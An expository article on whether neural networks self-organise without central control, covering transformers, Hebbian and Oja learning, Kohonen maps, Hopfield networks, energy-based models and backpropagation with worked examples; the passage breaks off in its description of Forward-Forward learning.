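# Self-organisation and distributed processing without central control in artificial neural networks

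## What would it mean for a neural network to have no central control?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple computing elements joined by weighted connections. Engineers choose the layout of the connections and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights using many examples until the error is small. The engineers do not write out the steps by which the network recognises a face or continues a sentence. Language models, image recognisers and speech systems are all built this way.

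In the usual designs of neural networks, no element directs the others, which is why people often compare the networks with ant colonies and flocks of birds and call them self-organising. How good the comparison is depends on what counts as central control. A network may run without central control but have been trained under it, and in nearly every case people chose what the network should learn to do.

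### Units, weights and training

The basic element is a unit, also called a neuron after the brain cells that inspired it. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight (the adjustable strength) of the connection it came along, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

aᵢ = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + bᵢ )

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, or its value on a given input; wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i; and bᵢ is an adjustable constant. A common choice for f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With this function, a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.25, and a constant of zero has a sum of 0.75 and therefore an activation of 0.75. If training lowers the second weight to −2, the sum falls to −1 and the activation becomes zero. Without a nonlinear f, any number of layers would be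 equivalent to a single one.

Units usually sit in layers. The first holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each later layer computes its activations from the layers before it. A unit's activation depends only on the values that reach it, not on the network as a whole, and all the units in a layer can compute at once.

The weights start at random values. Training then needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69; a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.61. The training program works out the gradient, the list of slopes that gives the effect on the loss of a slight change in each weight, by an algorithm called backpropagation. It then moves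 every weight a small step downhill,

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step, and repeats this on fresh examples.

Developers usually freeze the weights once training ends, so a new input changes only the activations. A chatbot that adapts to a user's preferences halfway through a conversation normally does so with the same weights as before; only the text it is processing has grown. Training and running are therefore separate processes, and one could have central control while the other had none.

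### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that makes the flow of information easy to follow. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream through a matrix of weights ("reading") and adds its result back in ("writing"). At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

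Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from one position to another. For position i, a head computes a share Aᵢⱼ for each position j up to and including i, with the shares summing to one, and outputs

hᵢ = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, the matrix V picks out what to copy, and the matrix O fixes where in the receiving stream the copy lands. The shares depend on how well the contents of the two positions match, so the same head can draw on different words in different sentences. The other kind of component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network of ordinary units that works on each position separately.

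The heads in a layer work independently of one another, and each adds its own output to the stream. Textbooks usually describe them as a single block, in which the model joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting this matrix into one piece per head and adding the results gives exactly the same output. A head can therefore affect other components only in later layers, through what it adds to the stream. This follows from the algebra, so it holds for large models too. Elhage and colleagues based their account of what particular heads do on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

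To find out what a component contributes, researchers use ablation. They run the network, replace the component's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measure the change in the output. If predictions get worse on French text but stay the same on English, the component probably does something specific to French. A large effect shows that the output depended on the component, but not that the component controlled the rest of the network, because a component can be necessary without directing the others.

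### Complex systems and self-organisation

The idea of order without central control comes from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) adopts the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's definition of a complex adaptive system, in which "large networks of components with simple rules of operation and no ..." give rise to complex collective behaviour, information processing and adaptation.

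In *Measuring complexity*, Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) say a complex system must meet five conditions: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to its environment. It must also show at least one of eight products of those conditions, among them self-organisation, modularity, memory and adaptive behaviour. The absence of a controller enters the definition only through self-organisation, which they describe as order arising from a very large number of uncoordinated interactions. Taken literally, their definition lets a system with a controller count as complex if it shows one of the other products.

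Neural networks easily meet some of these conditions. They have many units and connections, and they begin in disorder. *Towards a Definition of Complex Software System* (2023) uses them as its example of software in which order emerges from disorder, because learning forms patterns from random weights while the individual neurons still look disordered. It is less clear whether neural networks meet the feedback condition. Signals travel only one way in a single pass through a plain layered network. But training involves feedback, because each adjustment depends on the errors left by earlier ones, and so does text generation by a language model, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. So a network in training looks more like a complex system than a finished network does on a single pass.

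Self-organisation has no agreed definition. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Self-Organization* (1997) calls something self-organising if, "left to itself, it tends to become more organized". *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2020) requires that no central authority, either among the components or outside them, impose the pattern. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) quotes a looser definition, of complexity science, in which global structure arises "often without external intervention". The word "often" matters for neural networks because they hardly ever learn without some outside intervention. On the strict reading, self-organisation is the growth of ordered structure from interactions among parts, without any part or outside agent specifying that structure.

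Whichever definition one prefers, order alone does not show that a system organised itself. Wiesner and Ladyman compare the traffic lanes that ants form on the way to food with the checkout lines in a supermarket. Both are orderly, and measuring the order would not reveal that only the supermarket has a management. One has to know how the order came about. *Emergence* (2025) treats self-organisation as a causal claim for much the same reason. A theorist proposes it as the mechanism behind some order, as an economist might to explain a stable price of bread in a city with no policy on bread. Finding neat structure inside a trained network therefore does not prove that the network organised itself, and one has to look at the training to establish that.

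### The observer's choice of level and purpose

Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, argue that whether a system counts as self-organizing depends partly on how an observer describes it. They measure disorder by statistical entropy, H = −Σ P(s) log P(s), which is high when probability is spread evenly over the possible states s and low when it is concentrated in a few.

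Their example is a system with four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. At the start, a1 and b1 each have a probability of 0.1, and a2 and b2 each have 0.4. Later, a1 and a2 each have 0.2, and b1 and b2 each have 0.3. An observer may follow all four states or lump them into pairs, which is a simple case of coarse-graining.

| Description of the system | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
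| All four states | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| Two groups: a1 with a2, b1 with b2 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Two groups: a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The same change counts as an increase in order on the second description and a decrease on the other two. Similarly, when scattered, motionless agents in a swarm start moving towards a common centre, their positions become more ordered, but their velocities, which were all zero, become less ordered.

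Whether a system counts as organised also depends on purpose, because Gershenson and Heylighen take organisation to be structure that serves a function. They borrow an example from the cybernetician Stafford Beer. Ice cream that melts on a table has become disorganised for anyone who wanted to eat it, but physically it has only reached equilibrium with the room, which an observer could call order. They conclude that any dynamical system counts as self-organising under a suitable description, and that self-organisation is a way of modelling systems rather than a class of them.

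That seems too strong if it means that the label is arbitrary. Once the observer has fixed a description, whether the entropy falls is a matter of fact. Gershenson and Heylighen themselves give a condition that the dynamics must meet. Entropy can fall only if, for at least one state, the probabilities of moving into it from every state, itself included, add up to more than one. Their argument does rule out saying that a system self-organises without mentioning the level or the purpose. Gershenson and colleagues take a practical line and keep the term for cases where someone sees a large-scale pattern and wants to know how the small scale produces it. Neural networks fit that description well. The purpose, though, normally comes from the developers, who choose the loss, and a trained network counts as organised because its loss is low.

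### Three questions about control

"No central control" can mean that no component directs the computation while the system runs, that no component directs the learning, or that no one outside the system specifies its goal. Some familiar systems lack central control in one of these senses but have it in another, though people often treat the three as the same.

In a heating system, the thermostat is a controller, a component whose output determines what other components do. It compares the room's temperature with the setting on the dial and switches the boiler on or off. The person who sets the dial chooses the goal but need not be involved while the system runs. An ordinary thermostat does not learn, so nothing in the system directs learning.

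A computer's processor is the plainest example of central control at run time. Its control unit turns each instruction of a program into signals that operate the memory and the arithmetic circuits. The processor does not learn, and its goal comes from the programmer. Neural networks run on processors like this, but the control unit only schedules their arithmetic. It does not determine how strongly one unit of the network affects another, and the same weights give essentially the same answers on a different chip. A network may therefore have no central controller even though its hardware has one. Here too the answer depends on the level of description, which for neural networks is the level of units and weights.

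Ant colonies seem to lack central control on all three counts. In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*, the biologist Deborah Gordon explains that no ant gives orders and that the queens only lay eggs. A harvester ant leaves the nest to forage after it has met enough ants coming back with food. When food is plentiful, foragers return sooner, so more ants go out. Gordon and a colleague coated glass beads in the scent of ants doing a particular task, and could change a colony's behaviour by varying how often its ants met the beads. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) models this regulation from the rate of brief contacts, without trails to particular places.

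The foraging rule comes from natural selection, which is the closest thing to learning in this example but works over generations of colonies. Gordon has followed about 300 colonies in Arizona since 1985 and used DNA to match offspring colonies to their parents. The colonies that reproduced tended to be those that saved water by foraging less on hot, dry days, although nobody had set saving water as a target.

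*Dynamics of Complex Systems Built as Coupled Physical, Communication and Decision Layers* (2015) raises the possibility that a rule shared by every agent may amount to central control. The shared rule does constrain every ant in a colony, but each ant applies it to its own encounters. A controller such as a thermostat collects information and sends back instructions on a small scale, and no component does this for the whole colony. The case for calling the rule a controller is stronger in systems whose rule somebody designed.

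Robot swarms are a case of that kind. In experiments with more than a thousand robots, engineers have shown that a swarm can assemble itself with no robot in command, although its makers decided what it should do. Complexity researchers call this deliberate form guided self-organisation, which *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes as steering a system's own dynamics towards a desired configuration. An ordinary neural network is more like such a swarm than an ant colony. People choose its loss and training data, but in the designs described above no unit has the job of directing the others at run time. It is harder to decide whether anything directs the learning, since each weight is adjusted using an error that the training program measures at the network's output.

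### Controllers and hubs

Even if a network is designed without a central controller, training could in principle give some group of units broad influence over the rest. Some designs also include a little control from the start. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small trained component called a router controls only its own layer, where it selects which blocks of units process each token.

A hub is a shared channel that many components write to and read from, and it need not control any of them. In an office, a noticeboard is a hub, while the manager who assigns the work is a controller. The residual stream is a hub by design. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only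 64 or 128, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream and never interact. Removing the stream would wreck the model, just as removing a controller might, which makes a hub easy to mistake for a controller.

Information and instructions are not sharply distinct in a network, since both are vectors of numbers. *Talking Heads* examined a mechanism in two language models that selectively suppresses items in a text. Earlier layers write a signal into a small part of the residual stream, and later layers read it. The signal changes what the later components do, so its source has some control over them. A central controller would need this kind of influence over most of the network and on most tasks.

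## How can units organise themselves with only local rules?

Local rules let a network learn with little central direction. A local rule changes a weight using only quantities available at the two units that the weight connects, so it needs no measure of how well the whole network is doing. With local or nearly local rules, networks can pick out the main pattern in their inputs, sort themselves into maps and recall stored memories from fragments. The clearest examples are three models from 1982, by Erkki Oja, Teuvo Kohonen and John Hopfield. By then researchers had been arguing for decades about whether a machine can organise itself.

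### Early self-organising machines

The argument began with the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (1999) credits a 1947 paper by Ashby with the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* credits Farley and Clark of Lincoln Laboratory, but their paper came out in 1954.

In a companion paper, Ashby (1947) treated the cerebral cortex as a purely physical system. He argued that if its organisation can change in many ways, the changes must lead automatically to more and more states of equilibrium. Roughly, stable arrangements accumulate because they persist while others keep changing. Ashby later extended the idea to all isolated deterministic systems. Shalizi considers this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems never settle.

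Ashby also designed the homeostat, a machine that could change its own connections. Jeffrey Goldstein describes it in an introduction to Ashby (1962), *Principles of the self-organizing system*. A few essential variables had to stay within working limits. When a change in the surroundings pushed one outside these limits, a higher level of the machine randomly reset the lower level's connections. If the new connections worked, the machine carried on; otherwise it failed.

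Ashby denied that a machine could, by itself, change from a bad way of behaving to a good one. "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense," he wrote, as quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*. He defined a system's organisation as the rule that turns its present state into its next one. If that rule seems to vary with the state, a larger, fixed rule must cover all the cases. If the rule varies with some outside input, the system is not organising itself.

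The argument applies to neural networks. The rule governing a network's activations changes as its weights change, but if the weights are counted as part of the state, the network follows a single fixed learning rule, with inputs from outside. Shalizi replies that most people don't use "self-organisation" to mean a change in the rule, and that seems right. A network with a fixed learning rule can still self-organise, as long as the rule does not specify the resulting structure.

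Engineers in the 1950s used the term more loosely, calling a system self-organising if it changed its basic structure in response to its experience and environment. The best-known example was the perceptron, developed late in that decade by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In its standard form, signals ran forwards from sensors, through units with fixed random connections, to output units with adjustable weights. After a wrong answer, the training procedure added the input values to the weights or subtracted them, depending on the direction of the error. Each correction was simple and used little information, but someone had to supply the right answer.

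### Hebb's rule and Oja's correction

The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed a rule in 1949 that needs no right answer: strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active together. For a unit with inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and output y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the usual mathematical version is

Δwᵢ = η y xᵢ

where Δwᵢ is the change in the weight and η is a small learning rate. The rule is fully local. It is also unstable, because a larger weight produces a larger output, which in turn produces a larger increase in the weight. Take a unit with a single input that always equals 1, a weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first step raises the weight to 1.1, the second to 1.21, and after a hundred steps it exceeds 13,000.

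Lecture slides from MIT give a short proof that the problem is general. The squared length of the weight vector, |w|² = Σ wᵢ², changes at the rate

d|w|²/dt = 2 Σ wᵢ (dwᵢ/dt) = 2ηy Σ wᵢxᵢ = 2ηy²

A square is never negative, so the weights grow whenever the unit responds and never shrink back.

One remedy is to divide all of a unit's weights by their overall length after each step. But then the new value of each weight depends on all the others, so the rule is no longer local. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, found a way round this. If the weight vector has length 1 and the learning rate is small, a Hebbian step stretches it to a length of about 1 + ηy². Dividing by that number has almost the same effect as subtracting ηy²wᵢ from each weight, which gives

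Δwᵢ = η y (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

The other weights now matter only through the output y, which is already available at the receiving unit. In the example with one input, a weight of 2 falls to 1.4 in one step and a weight of 0.5 rises to about 0.54, so both move towards 1.

Oja also showed that if each input averages zero, the weights settle on the first principal component of the data, the direction along which the inputs vary most. The Hebbian term makes the weights grow fastest in that direction, while the subtracted term shrinks them equally in all directions, so eventually only that direction is left. If a unit has two inputs that vary equally and tend to rise and fall together, its weights both end up at about 0.71 or both at about −0.71, depending on their starting values. If the inputs are one fixed pattern plus random noise, the weights come to match the pattern without any outside signal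 identifying it.

The proof requires that one direction have more variance than any other and that the learning rate shrink over time. It also covers only a single unit. Two such units with the same inputs would learn the same component, up to its sign. To learn different components, the units have to affect one another.

### Kohonen's self-organising map

Kohonen (1982), in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, arranged the units on a grid and let neighbours learn together. Every unit has a fixed place on the grid and a weight vector mᵢ, which starts at random and has one entry for each input value. In the form that Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, describes, training repeats four steps:

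1. Present an input x.
2. Find the best-matching unit, or winner, whose weight vector lies closest to x.
3. Move the winner's weights, and those of its neighbours on the grid, towards the input.
4. Slightly reduce the size of the moves and the width of the neighbourhood.

The third step uses the formula

mᵢ ← mᵢ + h (x − mᵢ), with h = α exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance on the grid between unit i and the winner, α is the size of the winner's own move, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose three units in a row have single weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the input is 1. The middle unit wins. If h is 0.5 for the winner and 0.25 for its neighbours, the weights become 0.4, 0.95 and 0.55. The neighbours were poor matches but moved anyway, because of where they sit.

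Neighbours' weights become similar because they share many of their moves. Each unit is also a neighbour of several others, and Kohonen argued that these overlapping changes can be compatible only if the whole grid becomes ordered. The wide neighbourhood at the start produces the rough layout. Kohonen advises starting with a neighbourhood width σ of about half the grid's diameter and reducing it over about 1,000 steps, followed by perhaps ten times as many steps of fine adjustment. The width should never reach zero, because the process can then no longer order the units.

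One of Kohonen's 1982 experiments shows how little of the result has to be specified in advance. He put ten units in a row and gave each five inputs, picked at random from twenty filters tuned to random frequencies. He then played the network pure tones of random pitch. After 2,000 tones, the frequency each unit responded to most strongly increased along the row, from 0.55 to 0.98 in arbitrary units, with only the last unit out of place. In another run, of 3,500 tones, it decreased from 0.99 to 0.59. The rule produced an ordered row both times, but which end responded to high frequencies was a matter of chance.

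The map also gives more units to the kinds of input that occur most often, roughly in proportion to their frequency. Although the map organises itself, the designer has to choose how far and how strongly units affect their neighbours. When the neighbourhood was too narrow, Kohonen's two-dimensional maps could shrink to a ring, and when it was too wide, all the weight vectors could converge on the same value. If neighbours affected one another too weakly, a few units could end up responding to most of the inputs.

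Finding the winner requires comparing every unit with the input and picking the best match, so it is not a local operation. On an ordinary computer, the training program makes this comparison, which is a small but essential form of central control. Mutual inhibition can select the winner without it. For example, two units might start with activations of 1.0 and 0.8, and each repeatedly subtract half of the other's activation from its own, stopping at zero. Their activations are 0.6 and 0.3 after one round, and 0.45 and 0 after two. Only the unit with the stronger response is still active, although no component has compared the two.

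In Kohonen's neural version, each unit excites its near neighbours and inhibits those somewhat further away. Kohonen simulated a row of such units with a smooth hump of input. When the interactions were weak, the activity followed the input, but above a critical strength it gathered into a compact cluster about as wide as the range of excitation. The cluster identifies the winner and the neighbours that should learn with it. But to save time, he replaced the settling process in most of his later simulations with a formula whose threshold depended on the largest input to any unit, which reintroduced the global comparison.

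By 2013, Kohonen had concluded that attempts to build the neighbourhood function purely from neural components had failed. He thought the early neural models lacked a separate factor that controls how readily connections change without adding to the signals. He suggested that in a brain, a chemical spreading from active places could do this. Diffusion would still be decentralised, but it is more than a rule about pairs of connected units. The schedule for shrinking the neighbourhood also applies to the whole grid at once. The self-organising map therefore organises itself in the sense that no one specifies the layout, but its usual implementation relies on some central coordination.

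### The Hopfield network

Hopfield's model comes closer to pure local interaction. Signals in a perceptron only run forwards, whereas Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, studied units that also send signals back to one another. The network works as an associative memory, recovering a whole stored item from part of it or from a damaged copy.

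In the simplest version, each unit i has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1 and connects to every other unit. To store K patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to the sum of the products of their values,

wᵢⱼ = Σ ξᵢξⱼ (summed over the K patterns)

where ξᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern, and leaves out connections from a unit to itself. This is Hebb's rule again: the weight rises if the two units agree in a pattern and falls if they disagree. To recall a pattern, the network starts in some state, and the units update one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up what it receives,

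hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

and takes the value +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. If the sum is zero, it stays as it is. No clock has to keep the units in step.

Suppose four units store the single pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). The weights between the first and third units and between the second and fourth are +1, and the other four weights are −1. The network starts from (+1, +1, +1, −1), which is the pattern with an error in the second place.

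| Unit | State | Sum it receives | State after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the second unit would change if updated, so it does not matter which unit updates first. Once the second unit flips, the pattern is complete and no unit changes again.

When the starting state is more ambiguous, the order in which units update can decide the outcome. The state (+1, +1, −1, −1) differs from the stored pattern in two places. The network moves towards the stored pattern if the second unit updates first, but towards the equally stable mirror image (−1, +1, −1, +1) if the first unit does.

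To show that the network always settles, Hopfield defined an energy,

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ (over all i and j with i ≠ j)

which is low when most pairs of units agree with the sign of the weight between them. In the example, the starting state satisfies three of the six pairs and violates the other three, so its energy is 0. The stored pattern satisfies all six, for an energy of −6.

The energy can only fall as units change state. The terms that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The unit flips only if its state has the opposite sign to hᵢ, so each flip changes its contribution from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ|. This lowers the energy by 2|hᵢ|, which in the example is 2 × 3 = 6. A network of N units has only 2ᴺ states, so the energy must eventually stop falling, and the network comes to rest in a state where no single flip would lower the energy.

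The argument requires that units update one at a time and that weights be symmetric, meaning they have the same strength in both directions. If two units joined by a weight of −1 both start at +1 and update together, they keep flipping between −1 and +1 forever. Hopfield tested random asymmetric weights on 30 units and found that the network usually still settled, though sometimes it cycled or wandered among a few similar states.

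The same mathematics describes certain magnets, in which many small magnetic elements each align with the pull of the others. Sompolinsky (1988) traces the analogy to William Little in 1974. In both the network and the magnet, each local update reduces the energy, a quantity that an observer can calculate but no unit measures or uses. This is probably the clearest demonstration that a network can do useful work at run time with no component in charge, although someone still chooses the patterns it should remember.

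The network can store only a few patterns relative to its number of units. When it is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes N − 1 to each unit's sum, with the correct sign. If the K stored patterns are random, the other K − 1 contribute noise with a typical size of √((K − 1)(N − 1)). With 100 units and 15 patterns, the signal is 99 and the noise about 37, so an occasional unit receives a sum with the wrong sign. Its error then adds to the noise at other units.

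Hopfield used units with values of 0 and 1, which suffer more interference. In a network of 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half settled within five errors of the stored pattern, and the rest ended up far away. He put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for N units. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 0.14N if a few wrong units are acceptable, and at most N/(4 log N) if every pattern has to be perfect. For 1,000 units, that is about 140 patterns in the first case and at most about 36 in the second.

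Even below the storage limit, the network can settle into states that nobody stored. In Hopfield's tests with 30 units and five patterns, about 10 per cent of random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Above the limit, new patterns make every stored pattern irretrievable, because each weight carries a share of every pattern. Hopfield also found a local remedy for this, which is to restrict each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3. New patterns then gradually overwrite the oldest ones, and recent ones survive.

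### What the local rules could not do

The rules of Hebb, Oja and Kohonen depend on the statistics of the input, which may have little to do with what the user needs. If photographs of faces differ more in lighting than in who they show, an Oja unit will learn to respond to lighting. Kohonen warned that raw images are usually unsuitable as input for his maps, because shifts, rotations and changes of light outweigh the differences that matter. Hopfield likewise assumed that something else had already extracted the features of an image, so both models left a large part of perception to the designer.

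Rules that compare units in pairs can also miss structure altogether. For example, a network of three units might be trained on the four patterns in which the third value is the product of the first two: (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1). Any two units agree in two patterns and disagree in the other two, so every Hebbian weight is zero. The network therefore learns nothing about the relation, even though the first two values determine the third. A perceptron with adjustable weights only at its output also fails on this relation if it receives the first two values directly.

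Hidden units, which belong to neither the input nor the output, can solve such problems by computing useful combinations of the inputs, but they are hard to train. When the final answer is wrong, the activations at the two ends of a hidden connection are not enough to determine whether a stronger or a weaker weight would have helped. Backpropagation determines this with an error signal carried back from the output, and this is the main reason the field adopted it. Montanari and colleagues point out that the signal depends on activations and weights in all the later layers, so the learning rule is not local.

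### Energy-based networks since Hopfield

Another line of work kept the energy function and changed what surrounds it. The Boltzmann machine, from the 1980s, adds hidden units and random noise to Hopfield's design. The noise sometimes pushes the network uphill, so that over time it visits many states, with low-energy states the most frequent. Its learning rule is

Δwᵢⱼ = η (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ running freely)

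where the brackets stand for averages. The first term is Hebb's rule, applied while the data hold the visible units in place. The second weakens whatever associations the network produces when left alone. Learning stops changing the weights, on average, once the two agree. Each weight uses only the activity at its own two ends, although the whole network has to switch between the two conditions together.

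Dense associative memories raise the storage limit instead. The Hopfield energy is, apart from a constant, the negative sum of the squared overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern. A dense memory replaces the square with a steeper function, so the best-matching pattern outweighs the combined noise from the rest. According to Montanari and colleagues, raising the overlap to the power n lets the number of patterns grow as Nⁿ⁻¹, where N is the number of units, and an exponential function increases it to about 2 to the power N/2. For 100 units, that is about a million billion patterns. A cubic energy also captures the relation among three units that pairwise weights missed, because it contains products of three values.

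To gain this extra capacity, a network with a cubic energy needs interactions among three units at once, or additional hidden units to stand in for them. In one common design with only pairwise connections, each pattern has its own hidden unit, so the number of hidden units grows with the number of memories. These networks settle without a controller, but researchers often train them by backpropagation, which sets the weights using errors from across the whole network.

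Oscillator networks store patterns in the relative timing of rhythmic units, which swing either together or in opposition. Montanari and colleagues describe how a designer can set the strength of one extra coupling term for the whole network so that the stored patterns are stable and all other binary patterns are unstable. This removes the meaningless resting states that occur in Hopfield networks.

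Equilibrium propagation goes furthest towards learning a set task with local changes. The network first settles freely on an input. Then a weak extra force nudges its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. Each weight changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β)(sᵢsⱼ after the nudge − sᵢsⱼ before it)

where β is the strength of the nudge and the states s can now take intermediate values. As β approaches zero, these changes follow the true gradient of the loss, provided that the network has settled into a stable state. The connections themselves carry the error to the hidden units, so no separate backward pass is necessary. Someone must still supply the right answer and choose the loss, as with backpropagation, which developers continue to use for nearly all large models. The two methods differ mainly in how information about the error reaches each weight.

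## Is backpropagation a central controller?

Backpropagation computes the gradient that nearly every large neural network learns from. It looks partly decentralised, because each weight changes according to signals at its two ends, but also partly centralised, because one of those signals starts as an error that the training program measures at the output.

### How an error reaches each weight

Let zᵢ be the sum that unit i receives, so that its activation is aᵢ = f(zᵢ). The weight wᵢⱼ affects the loss L only through zᵢ, and a slight rise in the weight raises zᵢ in proportion to aⱼ, the activation at the sending end. By the chain rule of calculus,

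∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢ aⱼ, where δᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ

The quantity δᵢ is the unit's error signal, the slope of the loss with respect to its sum. For an output unit, it follows directly from comparing the output with the target. A hidden unit j affects the loss only through the units it feeds, so its error signal is a weighted total of theirs:

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ δᵢ

Here f′(zⱼ) is the slope of f at the unit's current sum. The training program applies this formula layer by layer from the output back to the input, then changes each weight by −η δᵢ aⱼ.

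In this example, a network has an input of 1, two linear hidden units and one linear output unit, so every slope f′ is 1. The input weights are 0.5 and 0.2, so these are also the hidden activations. The output weights are 0.4 and 0.1, which makes the output 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the output's error signal is 0.22 − 1 = −0.78. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weights as follows.

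| Weight | Old value | Slope of the loss | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | −0.78 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.312 | 0.5312 |
| Input to hidden unit 2 | 0.2 | −0.78 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.078 | 0.2078 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 0.4 | −0.78 × 0.5 = −0.390 | 0.4390 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | 0.1 | −0.78 × 0.2 = −0.156 | 0.1156 |

The output rises to about 0.257, and the loss falls from 0.304 to 0.276. Each weight's slope is the same error, −0.78, multiplied by values near that weight in the network.

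The update is as local as Hebb's rule, but it uses an error signal in place of the receiving unit's activation. The value of that error signal is not local, because it depends on weights later in the network. If the second output weight in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the output would be 0.18, and the weight into the second hidden unit would have to fall to 0.1918, even though the activations at its two ends would be the same as before.

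Backpropagation also has requirements that a purely local rule avoids. Each connection has to carry the error back with the same weight it uses to carry activations forward, which neuroscientists doubt that real synapses can do. Each unit has to keep its activation until the error arrives, and the weights have to stay fixed in the meantime because the formula assumes that both passes use the same weights.

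In a network with many outputs, each output has its own error, and backpropagation sends each hidden unit its own weighted mixture of these errors. This correction gives the unit much more specific information than a single measure of the network's overall performance would.

### Does gradient training count as self-organisation?

The argument that training counts as self-organisation starts from what people leave unspecified. A loss specifies what the output should be, but not what any hidden unit should do. In the worked step, the first hidden unit's input weight grew four times as much as the second's. That ratio came from the output weights, which start at random in a real network, so nobody chose it. The economist Friedrich Hayek described markets as a spontaneous order, resulting from human action but not from human design. Similarly, engineers write the training procedure and gather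 the data, but they have to examine the trained network to find out how it solves the problem.

A more ambitious version treats the network in training as a system of units that exchange signals in both directions. Each weight changes by the product of the forward and backward signals that have just passed through its connection, regardless of how the other weights are about to change. Similarly, each bee in an overheated hive reacts to the heat it feels, and the bees' combined reactions cool the hive without coordination. On this view, the loss affects every unit as the heat affects every bee, and the units' combined changes reduce the loss.

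The comparison with bees fails on how the signal arrives, because a bee feels the air around it but a hidden unit has no direct contact with the loss. The training program has to calculate the loss at the output and then a separate correction for each unit. Montanari and colleagues stress that this takes coordination, with repeated forward and backward passes and synchronised updates to a huge number of weights. They contrast it with learning in brains, which researchers believe arises from local, continuous interactions.

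*Teleodynamic Learning a new Paradigm For Interpretable AI* (2026) goes further and denies that standard optimisation self-organises at all. It argues that real emergence needs several coupled processes and a dependence on history, while the result of ordinary training is "fully determined by the objective and the initial condition". That test is too strict, because it would also exclude the Hopfield network, a standard example of self-organisation whose outcome is determined by its starting state and a fixed rule once the order of updates is settled. Ordinary training also depends on history. Large networks have many different settings of the weights with similar losses, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

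Separating the three senses of central control makes the dispute easier to settle. Backpropagation controls nothing at run time, because it normally ends with training. The network adapts during training and stays fixed afterwards, which also answers the common objection that neural networks are not spontaneous orders because a finished network does not adapt.

Learning in these networks is centrally controlled, although no unit in the network is the controller. The loss and the backward pass together collect information in one place and return a correction to every weight. They fit the definition of a controller better than anything in an ant colony does. But the corrections are only slopes, valid for a small step from the current weights, and they contain no plan of the finished network. The goal also comes from outside the network.

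Whether the result organised itself then depends on the level of description. When people label a million photographs and train a network to reproduce the labels, they specify the pattern in its answers but not the features that its hidden units come to represent. Those features meet the strict definition of self-organisation, though they form under strong outside pressure. Guided self-organisation, the term complexity researchers use for robot swarms, seems the best description.

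### Forward-Forward learning

If the shared error is what makes training central, one can ask how well networks learn without it. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Every layer has its own loss, based on a quantity called goodness, which is usually the sum of its squared activations. For image recognition, training goes as follows:

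1. Make a positive example, an image with its correct label written into the input, and a negative example, an image with a wrong label.
2. Run both through the first layer and calculate the goodness of each.
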